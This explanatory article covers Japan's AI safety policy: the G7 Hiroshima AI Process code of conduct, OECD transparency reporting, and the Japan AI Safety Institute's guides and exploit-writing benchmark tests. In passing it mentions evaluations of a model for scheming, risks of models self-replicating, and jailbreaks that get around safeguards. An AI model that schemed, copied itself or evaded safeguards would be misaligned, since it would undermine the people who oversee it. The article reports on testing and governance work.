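# Japan's turn toward frontier AI safety: the Hiroshima AI Process and the Japan AI Safety Institute

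## What was Japan's AI policy before 2023, and what changed that spring?

In May 2023 Japan, then chairing the G7 group of rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process, a negotiation on generative AI that by October had produced principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a public body that studies how to evaluate the safety of AI systems, followed on 14 February 2024. The Foreign Press Center Japan (2025) traces its founding to the AI Safety Summit that Britain had hosted the previous November. The Japanese government had previously mainly wanted more AI in the economy, and short accounts usually describe the change as a move from promoting AI to making it safe.

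The G7 is an informal forum of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. It has no founding treaty and cannot pass binding rules. The presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it sets the agenda, chairs the ministers' meetings and hosts the leaders' summit. Japan held the presidency in 2023. Fumio Kishida, prime minister from October 2021 to October 2024 and leader of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), held the summit in Hiroshima, the city he represented in parliament.

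Several Japanese ministries share responsibility for AI, and the Cabinet Office coordinates them under a minister for science and technology. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees telecommunications, led the G7 ministers' talks on AI in 2023 and has its own language-technology laboratory. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) pays for computing capacity and supports companies. The education ministry handles schools, research and copyright, and the Digital Agency works on AI in government offices. Ministers described these roles in written statements of 11 May 2023, attached to the Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), the minutes of the first meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council.

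Japan has relied on soft law for AI. In Japanese AI policy, soft law means guidelines and codes that carry no punishment, while hard law means statutory duties that the state can back with orders or penalties. As late as February 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Fact Sheet of AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) still described soft law as the main instrument. The International Bar Association's *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI* connects this habit with an older administrative preference for "regulation by guidance" over punishment. The criminal code and the copyright and privacy statutes still apply to people who use AI.

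### Guidelines before ChatGPT

Ichikawa's (2025) timeline of Japanese AI policy begins with a research centre in 2015, followed by a second in April 2016. That same month Japan, which chaired the G7 that year, brought a safety proposal to the other members. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* consists of eight principles for researchers. One is "controllability", which requires that humans be able to control a networked AI system. Another is safety, which requires that the system not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties. According to The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* (2016), published before the meeting, the minister presenting the draft would be Sanae Takaichi, later prime minister, and the guidelines would probably require emergency stops for AI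 programs that get out of control. The stated purpose was to encourage AI development while keeping humans safe.

In 2023, Japanese officials still treated the Cabinet Office's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, from March 2019, as the foundation of their AI policy. It starts from three values (human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and sets out seven principles, on human-centred use, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. Some of the principles set limits, at least on paper. AI must not infringe constitutional rights, people must decide for themselves how to use it, and society must not come to depend on a few particular systems. But the overall goal is an "AI-Ready Society" that has reorganised its schools, companies and data to get the most out of AI, and under the innovation principle the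 government is to remove regulations that stand in the way.

The Social Principles address testing only in general terms. The security principle calls for "proper assessment of risks", and the innovation principle for methods of confirming that AI is reliable. Neither singles out the most capable models. The document deliberately leaves AI undefined and applies its principles to "highly complex information systems in general", a category that includes hospital scheduling software as well as large language models. More practical guidance came later. J-AISI's fact sheet includes quality-management guidelines for machine learning that a national research institute issued in 2020. In July 2021, METI (2021) discussed non-binding guidelines, international standards and binding "horizontal" regulation, meaning one law for AI in every sector. That year the ministry issued guidance, which the OECD's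 entry on the *AI Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles Ver. 1.1* describes as practical help for developers and operators in applying the Social Principles.

Japan's AI policy before 2023 therefore went beyond promotion. Japan had ethical principles and had proposed international ones, but it had no enforceable AI-specific duties, and the 2019 principles included no policy on testing the most capable models as a separate class.

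### The ruling party's White Paper

After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) reacted before the government did. On 3 February 2023 the party set up a project team under the lawmaker Masaaki Taira. The team held seven hearings with officials, academics and companies in under two months. Its work led to the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023), or AI White Paper, which was in draft by 30 March and published in April.

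Most of it argues that Japan was falling behind. Taira's team thought large language models could trigger economic growth, and collected figures to show how badly placed Japan was to benefit. Japan ranked 29th of 63 economies for digital competitiveness. It produced 1.5% of papers at a leading computer-vision conference, against 45% for China and 21% for the United States. About 21% of Japanese companies had adopted AI, against 44% of American ones. The government had published national AI strategies from 2019 to 2022 but had no plan for one in 2023. The team therefore asked for a new national strategy directed by a central body, more computing capacity, more Japanese-language training data, and quick pilot projects in the civil service, such as drafting ministers' answers to parliament.

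The team gave less space to the risks but was specific about them. It warned that language models mix "plausible lies" into their answers in ways that readers find hard to notice, and that image and voice generators make fakes that people cannot tell from the real thing. It also mentioned invasions of privacy, cyberattacks and military use. The team said Japan should study countermeasures, including legal regulation, in three areas: serious human rights violations, national security, and improper interference in democratic processes.

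That was a departure, because the team was questioning soft law itself. It traced the Japanese approach to the 2019 principles and their phrase about a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework". The phrase originally concerned how countries should share the codes that developers write for themselves, but by 2023 it had become shorthand for domestic AI policy as a whole. Meanwhile, the European Union was preparing a law that sorted AI uses into four levels of risk, and members of both American parties were working on bills. The Liberal Democratic Party's summary slides, *AI ホワイトペーパー（要旨）* (2023), concluded that it was time to reconsider Japan's distance from Western regulation.

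The reasons given for this were largely commercial. AI products cross borders and the leading models were mostly Western, so a country with wholly different rules risked isolating its own market. The team argued that the risks of a separate framework would eventually outweigh the benefits. National security was another reason. The team mentioned no programme for testing the most capable models in its review of Japanese policy since 2019, and it did not propose one.

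### April and May 2023

Kishida met Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, in Tokyo on 10 April. It was Altman's first foreign trip since the chatbot's launch, and Italy had just temporarily banned it over privacy. The two discussed the merits of AI and its risks, "including privacy and copyright infringement", according to the Reuters report in Arab News, *OpenAI CEO considers opening office as Japan govt eyes adoption* (2023). Chief Cabinet Secretary Hirokazu Matsuno told reporters that the government would consider using ChatGPT if privacy and cybersecurity concerns could be resolved. Digital minister Taro Kono had already called for a "united message" on AI from the G7's digital ministers.

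On 25 April Kishida declared his support for industrial uses of generative AI, as Reuters reported in *Japan supports industrial use of AI* (2023). A few days later the G7 digital ministers met in Takasaki and agreed to set up a forum on the technology.

On 9 May, Kishida met six people in their thirties and forties who worked on AI. One of them, Takahiro Anno, played him a fake of his own voice that had taken two hours of machine learning to produce, according to Sim's *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima* (2023). At the meeting, Kishida announced a council of experts and officials. He said that the government would watch both the potential and the risks of AI, and that keeping up with the speed of the field was the big question, according to Jiji Press' *AI戦略会議を新設 有識者・関係府省で* (2023).

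The AI Strategy Council met for the first time two days later, for forty minutes. It replaced the AI Strategy Implementation Council, according to JST's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023). It had eight outside members, including a lawyer, the head of a cloud-computing company and a manager of manga artists and novelists. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Three of the members, Matsuo, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and the technology-policy scholar Arisa Ema, had helped write the 2019 principles, and Matsuo and Kitano had briefed Taira's team that winter.

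Officials gave the members a short agenda, the Cabinet Office's *AIを巡る主な論点*, with headings for use, risks and development. The first question under both use and development was whether Japan was behind. The minutes do not name the speakers. One member said that well-made hard law need not hinder innovation and could make business more predictable. Another wanted soft law wherever possible. A third feared that a country without its own large model would write safety standards by watching a black box from the outside, and would hold the technology back. One member reported that some people at a recent World Economic Forum conference wanted developers to go through something like drug approval before releasing a model, but nobody in the minutes took up the idea.

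At the Hiroshima summit of 19–21 May, the G7 leaders agreed to start the Hiroshima AI Process. On 26 May the AI Strategy Council completed its first product, *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理* (2023), a set of tentative discussion points that the members wrote in their own names as experts. The government also had an English version, *Tentative Summary of AI Issues*.

### Stated motives and named harms

Kishida gave the diplomatic motive on 11 May, when he told the council that AI was a global problem and that Japan, as G7 chair, had to show leadership in building common understanding and rules. He added that other countries were seeking a balance between promotion and regulation. The council's points of 26 May likewise call for Japan to take "a leading role in establishing international rules".

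The economic motive has the most detail behind it. In the points of 26 May, the members called for "a bold strategy so as not to fall behind". They said Japan had absorbed the combustion engine and built a world-leading car industry, but had moved too slowly and invested too little when the internet came. They warned that if Japan did not develop and use AI, its deficit in digital services, already said to be 4 trillion yen, could grow, its productivity could lag, and foreign suppliers could cut it off.

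Besides its diplomatic and economic aims, the policy was meant to reassure the public. On 26 May the members wrote that governments should address risks "so that people feel secure in society", and that "guardrails" were necessary to promote the development, provision and use of generative AI. They treated safety largely as a means to adoption, and Matsuno's condition of 10 April followed the same logic. But they also gave the protection of life, liberty, property and basic rights as their reason for surveying the risks broadly, and they placed risk ahead of use and development because they thought government had most to do there.

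An unnamed government source suggested a less official motive to the *Asahi Shimbun*. In the remark, which Sim quotes, Japan is the tortoise and the leading AI nations are the hares: "the tortoise is overtaking the hares as they are resting, due to regulations." One anonymous remark is weak evidence, but at least six cabinet ministers had by then publicly promoted ChatGPT as a way to raise productivity. Some in government may have seen lighter rules than Europe's as an advantage worth keeping, which is hard to reconcile with the worry expressed in the White Paper about distance from the West.

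The discussion points name seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- easier and more sophisticated crime
- disinformation that destabilises society
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- the use of generative AI in schools
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

For most of these, the members proposed relying first on existing law and considering new measures if it proved insufficient. They asked developers to disclose more about their data and methods. They came closest to outside testing in suggesting that third-party certification and audits be looked at as models when revising the guidelines.

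The members discussed catastrophic misuse only in a mild form. In their discussion of crime, they noted that a chatbot might explain how to make weapons, in a sentence that also mentioned cannabis, stimulants and narcotics, and they compared the problem to harmful search engine results. They did not mention biological or chemical weapons or mass casualties. When they wrote about research into controlling generative AI, they meant suppressing answers that would help fraudsters and weapon-makers.

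The seven risks do not include loss of control, meaning an AI system that its operators can no longer stop or correct. The closest reference is in an annex on debates abroad, which mentions the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The council members promised to keep identifying risks that might arise later. The ministry Takaichi led in 2016 had included human control among its eight principles that year, and she attended both council meetings in May 2023 as minister for science and technology.

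## What did the Hiroshima AI Process ask of AI developers?

G7 leaders began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023 and left the drafting to their digital ministers. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists intellectual property, foreign manipulation of information and the responsible use of AI among the subjects of the process. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, helped the ministers, who took its 2019 AI principles as their starting point. In July and August, OECD staff compiled a report on generative AI from material that G7 members supplied. The members' common worries included disinformation, privacy, copyright, fairness and security, and they hoped for gains in productivity and healthcare.

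The G7's digital ministers published ten draft principles in a statement on 7 September (G7, 2023). They called a code of conduct for developers "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". They were still discussing copyright and data protection, which became the subject of an eleventh principle by the end of October.

The negotiators also rewrote several of the ten principles, mostly to make them more demanding. In the September version, developers were to take safety measures before releasing a system, but in the October version they were to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout development and after release. The negotiators added incident reporting to the principle on sharing information. They weakened the principle on watermarks, which help people recognise AI-generated content, by adding the words "where technically feasible".

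On 30 October the leaders endorsed both the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct. In their statement, which the G7 (2023) issued two days before Britain's AI Safety Summit, they called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the code. They also told the ministers to finish a wider framework by the end of the year. The ministers endorsed this Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the G7 (2023) listed four elements:

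- the OECD's report on generative AI
- the Guiding Principles, now in a version for everyone who makes or uses advanced AI
- the Code of Conduct for developers
- joint projects, such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation

Reuters reported in October 2023 that Japan and the United States were more hands-off on regulation than the European Union. The G7 ministers left the choice of legal instrument open, though the published statements do not record which government argued for what. In September 2023 they wrote that jurisdictions could apply the principles through anything "from legal frameworks, to voluntary commitments", or a combination. In the code, the G7 asked developers to act while governments worked on "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The EU could therefore treat the code as a bridge to its AI Act, and Japan could keep its soft law.

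### The eleven principles and the code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out actions under each of the eleven principles. It is voluntary guidance for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", including foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The G7 set no size or capability threshold for "most advanced", so developers have to decide whether the code applies to them.

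Actions 1 and 2 concern risk before and after release. Developers should test their systems at several points, in secure environments, using both their own staff and independent outsiders. The only testing method the G7 names is red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or do harm. After release, developers should watch for misuse and make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses, for example by paying rewards.

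Actions 3, 4 and 5 deal with openness. For every significant release, a developer should publish a report on what the system can do, where it fails, which safety evaluations it ran and the results of red teaming. Developers should tell one another and, "as appropriate", public authorities about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They should also publish their policies for managing risk.

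Action 6, one of the more concrete parts of the code, covers security. Developers should keep model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) in a secure environment with limited access, and have a programme for detecting insider threats. Under Action 7, they should build tools that let users check whether a particular system produced a piece of content. The data attached to the content should identify the model or service but need not identify the user.

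The remaining actions are looser. Developers should prioritize research on reducing risks (Action 8) and systems that address problems such as climate change, health and education (Action 9). Action 9 therefore promotes building more useful AI, even though it is part of a safety document. Developers are "encouraged" to help write technical standards (Action 10), manage the quality of training data, and respect privacy and copyright (Action 11).

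What the code adds on severe risks is in Action 1, where developers "commit to devote attention" to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as AI that can "lower barriers to entry, including for non-state actors", to developing weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as systems that "enable vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use"
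- risks to health and safety, including AI that controls physical systems or interferes with critical infrastructure
- models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models"
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy or other law
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation
- a chain reaction from a single event that could affect as much as "an entire city"

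This goes well beyond the risks that Japan's AI Strategy Council had named in May. Self-replication is close to loss of control, although the G7 did not use that phrase. The new items may reflect the US government's influence more than Japan's. *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, by the American developer Inflection AI, describes the code as building on commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023.

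The G7 set no test or limit for any of the seven risks. Under a general clause, organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", but each developer judges which risks are substantial. The code also does not specify how to test systems, a gap that J-AISI later tried to narrow with its own guides.

The December version of the principles extended the same eleven to all "AI actors", including companies that deploy other firms' models and people who use models, including open-source ones. These actors should apply each principle where it is relevant to their role, and the ministers acknowledged that only developers can carry out some of them. Under a twelfth principle, everyone should improve their own digital literacy and, where appropriate, other people's, and share information about new risks. The Code of Conduct still applied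 only to developers.

### From text to follow-up

At home, the Japanese government also used soft law. The communications ministry and METI published the *AI Guidelines for Business* on 19 April 2024, asking companies that work with advanced AI to follow the Hiroshima principles. In *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025) count the guidelines among the documents meant to turn general principles into practical instructions.

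Kishida looked for supporters outside the G7. On 2 May 2024, at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, he announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which had 49 member countries and regions, most of them in the OECD. By January 2026 the group had grown to 57 countries and one region, according to Bogen and colleagues. Member governments support the principles, but membership places no duty on their companies.

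The G7 still had no way of knowing whether developers were following the code. Its ministers had promised in December 2023 to propose "monitoring tools and mechanisms", and in 2024, under Italy's presidency, they gave this task to the OECD. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) dates the commitment behind the OECD's work to a declaration the ministers made in Trento on 15 March. After a pilot that summer, the OECD opened the reporting framework, a questionnaire of 39 questions in seven sections, on 7 February 2025. The OECD publishes each organisation's answers in full under that organisation's name.

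### One duty, followed to a published answer

The principles, the code and the reporting framework build on one another. For example, Principle 1 asks developers to identify and reduce risks before they put a system on the market. Action 1 of the code calls for internal and independent testing, "in particular before deployment". Question 1c of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* then asks the organisation to describe how it tests a system's "fitness for moving beyond the development stage".

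OpenAI answered in April 2025 with its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, which describes red teaming by people and by automated tools. Before launching GPT-4o, the company worked with more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and had access to unfinished versions for several months. The independent evaluators METR and Apollo tested a later model, o1, for autonomy and for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. In its answer on red teaming, OpenAI gives no results and refers readers to its published documents for details. Elsewhere in the report, it explains that a model it rates "High" for a dangerous capability must have sufficient safeguards before release.

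Anthropic filed its report on the same day. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers question 1c with a single sentence that directs the reader to a section of the company's website. The two answers contain very different amounts of information, but the OECD accepted both. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, its staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but not whether its answers are true or its practices are good.

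A company that does not report faces no fine, inspection or request to explain, and the OECD's website does not list it. A company that has reported can lose its place on the list of participants if it fails to report again within a year, gives inaccurate information or acts against its own report. The OECD does not verify the answers, so someone else would normally have to discover any inaccuracy.

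### Who reported, and what they wrote

By late November 2026 the OECD's website listed 60 reports from about 44 organisations, 25 published in 2025 and 35 in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and, it appears, Google reported in both years, as did much of Japan's established technology industry, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI and Rakuten. Organisations listed under France published no reports in 2025 and ten in 2026, the year France held the G7 presidency. No organisation listed under Britain or Italy had reported, although both countries' governments agreed the code.

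Several leading developers, including Meta, xAI, Apple and Nvidia, have filed nothing, and neither has any Chinese laboratory. Participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's AI recommendation, and China meets none of these conditions. Bogen and colleagues point out that the same rule excludes organisations from 13 countries whose governments joined the Friends Group, among them Indonesia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates.

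Even public pledges to report have not reliably predicted which organisations would do so. When the OECD launched a revised questionnaire in May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, and the OECD (2026) published their names. Six months later, about twenty of them had a 2026 report on the website. Among the others that had pledged, the French developer Mistral had never reported, and Amazon and SoftBank each had only a report from 2025.

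In September 2025, the OECD analysed the first 20 organisations' reports and described their practices in *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Many organisations used red teaming. Those building highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they add further safeguards. Larger firms paid more attention to risks to society. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had made much progress with watermarks or similar tools. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses gave the information mainly in contracts.

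Bogen and colleagues, who read 24 reports and surveyed 110 people, were more critical. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practice, ten mixed this with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or other figures an outsider could use to judge whether the testing worked. Telecommunications and IT-services firms, which include many of the Japanese participants, described orderly committees and legal reviews but said little about the risks of frontier models. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of the study's authors had since joined Amazon. If those ties had any influence, they more likely softened the criticism.

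### Is a voluntary code worth having?

Critics object that the code is voluntary, general and unverified. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada can advance international AI governance at the G7* argues that, without evaluation, an organisation can fill in the whole questionnaire with incorrect facts. It proposes that governments require reporting, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding.

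Defenders of the code reply that countries as far apart on regulation as the G7's members could not have agreed on a binding text, and that a shared baseline lets a company reuse the same safety work in several of them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa compared the members' AI rules with the code and found them highly interoperable, meaning that the different rules fit together. This supports the baseline argument, but a good fit was likely from the start because the G7 built the code on policies its members already had and worded it broadly.

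The companies' reports suggest that binding law still matters more than the code. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, found that the companies emphasised EU legislation as a source of their approach to governing AI. The Hiroshima questionnaire gives those firms a shared format for describing work they do partly for other reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise drew on policies they had already published, so their reports are not evidence that the code changed their behaviour.

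Some participants told the OECD that writing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This benefit is modest, and probably larger for a firm with no safety staff than for a frontier laboratory.

The claim that reporting makes practices comparable has held up worst. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the same question so differently that a reader could not rank their testing from the answers. Participants also strongly opposed any ranking, arguing that it would penalise honest companies and discourage others from taking part. They have a point, since companies will leave a voluntary scheme that embarrasses them, but without rankings the scheme puts little pressure on a company with weak practices.

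The OECD has tried to fix part of the problem with version 2.0 of the questionnaire, launched on 28 May 2026. The new version is more structured, covers AI agents, and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and deployers. These changes should make it easier to compare similar companies. The OECD (2026) presented the new version mainly as a way to bring in small and medium-sized firms. Most newcomers since then have been companies that use or adapt AI, with Cohere of Canada the main exception. The OECD still does not verify what companies write. Its next analysis will draw on the reports it received by 1 September 2026.

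## Why did Japan create an AI Safety Institute, and what can it do?

The Hiroshima AI Process left developers to arrange their own testing. A government that wanted to check the results for itself needed people who could test AI systems. By December 2023, Britain and the United States had each founded an AI safety institute, and Britain had hosted the AI Safety Summit.

### From the British summit to the launch

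Japan's ruling party, the LDP, wanted the government to follow. On 14 December 2023 its digital policy headquarters issued *AIの安全性確保と活用促進に関する緊急提言* (2023), an urgent recommendation on making AI safe and promoting its use. The party praised the Hiroshima AI Process but warned that other countries were already looking beyond rule-making. It cited as evidence the British summit, the two new institutes, an American executive order on AI, and guidelines for secure AI development by agencies from 18 countries.

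The party asked for an institute that cut across ministries and employed experts in national security, cybersecurity and AI. The institute was to write standards, do research, train people in AI governance and work closely with its British and American counterparts. The party also wanted the government to consider a law requiring companies to follow the planned AI guidelines for business. Its main argument was that other countries had moved ahead. The request for security experts suggests some concern about danger, but the party described no particular threat.

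Kishida announced the institute a week later at a meeting of the AI Strategy Council. According to the minutes, he said that international awareness of AI safety was growing and that Britain and the United States had created research bodies. He said Japan needed one too, to cooperate with them, study evaluation methods and help write standards, and that he hoped to open it in January. He also asked the council to keep looking for ways to advance the regulation and use of AI together.

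Others at the meeting emphasized growth more. Takaichi, the science minister, opened it by noting that the government had secured about 300 billion yen for AI in a supplementary budget. One council member said foreign AI start-ups were coming to Japan because its environment was open and tolerant. Another, who had attended the British summit, came closest to arguing from danger, saying that some people would break the rules, deliberately or not, and that countering them would require powerful AI.

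J-AISI opened on 14 February 2024. METI's *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives only one reason for creating it, "the growing international interests about the AI safety". Akiko Murakami became its director. Murakami had worked in research and software development at IBM Japan before joining the insurer Sompo Japan in 2021, and has run J-AISI part-time while keeping an executive post at Sompo Japan.

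In May 2024 Kishida sent a video message to the next AI summit, in Seoul (Kishida 2024, *ＡＩソウル・サミット 首脳セッション 岸田総理発言*). He argued that countries had to reduce risks such as disinformation to get the most out of AI, and said J-AISI would work with foreign partners towards interoperable ways of evaluating safety.

Business confidence became a more explicit aim once J-AISI was running. In the May 2026 presentation *AISIの活動紹介*, Murakami said J-AISI's purpose was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. The presentation also mentions preventing AI-related events that threaten lives, property or national security. In the documents of 2023 and early 2024, the government had mostly argued that its allies had institutes and Japan needed one to work with them.

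### A secretariat under many ministries

J-AISI's secretariat is a unit inside the IPA, which METI and the Digital Agency oversee. A council run by the Cabinet Office sets government policy for J-AISI. A steering committee chaired by Murakami handles operations and reports to the council. Ten ministries and agencies took part at first, including the National Security Secretariat, the government's cybersecurity centre, the National Police Agency and the defence ministry. The health, agriculture and land ministries joined later.

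Much of J-AISI's scientific knowledge comes from outside its secretariat. J-AISI describes itself as "not an R&D organization" in its June 2024 slides, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*. That August, it signed a partnership agreement with the IPA and four national research institutes: RIKEN, the National Institute of Informatics, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST). AIST, for example, writes guidelines and standards and researches the technology behind safety evaluation, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025).

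METI's launch announcement gave J-AISI three provisional tasks:

- research on criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety
- study of how to carry out such evaluations
- cooperation with foreign institutes, such as the British and American ones

None of these tasks is to test or approve particular companies' models. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* had described a larger role, in which the institute would also accredit AI companies and help develop risk-assessment software. The software came out in 2025, but the accreditation role never materialized. Kishida had not mentioned accreditation in his announcement, so it may never have been settled policy.

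As of June 2024, J-AISI planned only to support "consideration of the nature of certification and accreditation". Its staff have since worked on international standards for assessing AI systems and studied "joint certification", which would combine a certificate for a company's management with one for its AI product. This work could help other bodies certify companies, but it doesn't give J-AISI the power to grant or refuse approval.

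### From a guide to a working test

The technical work began in January 2024, before J-AISI opened, when Japanese officials started comparing the terms and concepts in Japan's business guidelines with those in the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wanted to confirm that the two countries' approaches were compatible. J-AISI published the results in April and September 2024 and built its own guides on them, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025).

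The first of these, the *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, came out in September 2024. It is for people who develop or provide AI systems, and it covers ten subjects:

- toxic output
- misinformation and manipulation
- fairness and inclusion
- high-risk or unintended use
- privacy
- security
- explainability
- robustness
- data quality
- verifiability

For each subject, J-AISI describes the state a system should reach. A robust system, for instance, gives stable answers even when a user enters garbled data or a prompt designed to make it fail. J-AISI has since revised the guide, first to cover models that handle images and other media as well as text. IPA's *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026) cites version 1.20, from July 2026.

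J-AISI published a guide to red teaming in the same month. In March 2025 it added a worked example in which testers attacked a system that looks up outside documents before it answers. The example runs from the first risk scenarios through attack design to the final report.

Even with both guides, companies had to turn general descriptions into test questions, and many lacked the expertise. In September 2025, J-AISI therefore released an "evaluation environment", a free, open-source tool with ready-made test data based on the guides. Companies can run it as it is or adapt the code and data to their own products.

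A month later J-AISI set up a task force with about ten companies, including NTT, NEC, Fujitsu and Microsoft, to try the tool and suggest improvements. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026) describes their main difficulties. J-AISI showed companies what to examine, but there were no clear thresholds for an acceptable result, so staff lacked confidence in their decisions and might delay using generative AI. Companies also found it hard to show a financial return on safety work, and the tool had too little ready-made data for different uses.

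The ten subjects suit a customer-service chatbot better than a frontier model. "Toxic output" includes information that would help terrorists, and "security" covers malicious manipulation. But none of the ten corresponds to the risk, listed in the G7 code, of models copying themselves or training other models.

### Work with other institutes

J-AISI belongs to an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The members are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Japan and Singapore co-chaired the session there on evaluating models in several languages. The topic matters to both countries because a safeguard that works in English may fail in another language.

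The network also runs joint tests, in which several institutes evaluate the same model and compare results. The second exercise covered how to test models across languages, and the network released reports on the second and third in July 2025. These exercises were largely meant to improve testing methods. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety".

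Cooperation with South Korea is more recent. *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (Akinai, 2026) reports that 30 researchers and engineers from the two countries' institutes met on 8 and 9 October 2026 for the institutes' first joint technical workshop. The Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and on red teaming that uses more than text. The Japanese side presented JAI-Trust, a project to build safety benchmarks for generative AI in Japan. JAI-Trust has eight working groups, on subjects including bias, disinformation, information leaks, AI agents and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The institutes did not announce a signed agreement or a plan for joint work.

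### What J-AISI has tested

J-AISI's most substantial published test of a frontier-level capability dates from October 2026. It measured how well AI models could write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. On 2 October J-AISI reported that this ability had spread only to a limited extent among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It based this on a comparison of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with two of Anthropic's Claude models. But Z.ai had already released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August, and others reported that it was much better at attacks. J-AISI repeated the test and published new results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) describes them in detail.

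The testers used ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 tasks, each based on a known flaw in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. A model writes an exploit and submits it to a grading tool, which runs the code and records what the exploit achieved. Each task is scored from 0 to 16, with full marks for making V8 run code of the model's choosing. Each model generally had one attempt per task, with up to 300 exchanges.

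GLM-5.3 at first averaged 0.61 points, far below its predecessor. The testers found in the logs that the model had never called the grading tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled whether its reasoning mode was on and how its earlier reasoning was fed back to it, then retested both GLM models.

| Model | Average score (out of 16) | Tasks at the most advanced level |
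|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.37 | 0 |

J-AISI's conclusion of 2 October lasted four weeks. The rerun also shows how much results depend on the tester's skill, since the same model scored almost 14 times as high after the settings changed. Z.ai's own figure was about 8.7. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got about 9.8, but it counted the best of three attempts. The comparison with Claude is less certain, because J-AISI retested only the GLM models with the new settings.

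The testers ran V8 alone, without the protections that surround it in Chrome, so the result does not mean that GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary browser. The flaws were also already public, so the model may have seen solutions during training. J-AISI suggested that companies use such results, along with other information, to decide which flaws to fix first.

All of these models were already public when J-AISI tested them, and it could download the Chinese ones without permission. There is no public sign that J-AISI has tested a frontier model before release. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (March 2026) notes that the British and American institutes were evaluating models with private companies, and says Japan "also needs to explore cooperation" of this kind. At the time, J-AISI was only about to start building a system for third-party evaluation.

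J-AISI has agreements with two leading developers, but neither appears to provide early access to models, since the official summaries don't mention access. The agreement with Anthropic, signed on 29 October 2025, covers the exchange of information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). In a looser agreement signed on 29 May 2026, J-AISI and OpenAI agree to exchange views and "explore opportunities for cooperation" on evaluation and cybersecurity, according to the institute's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026).

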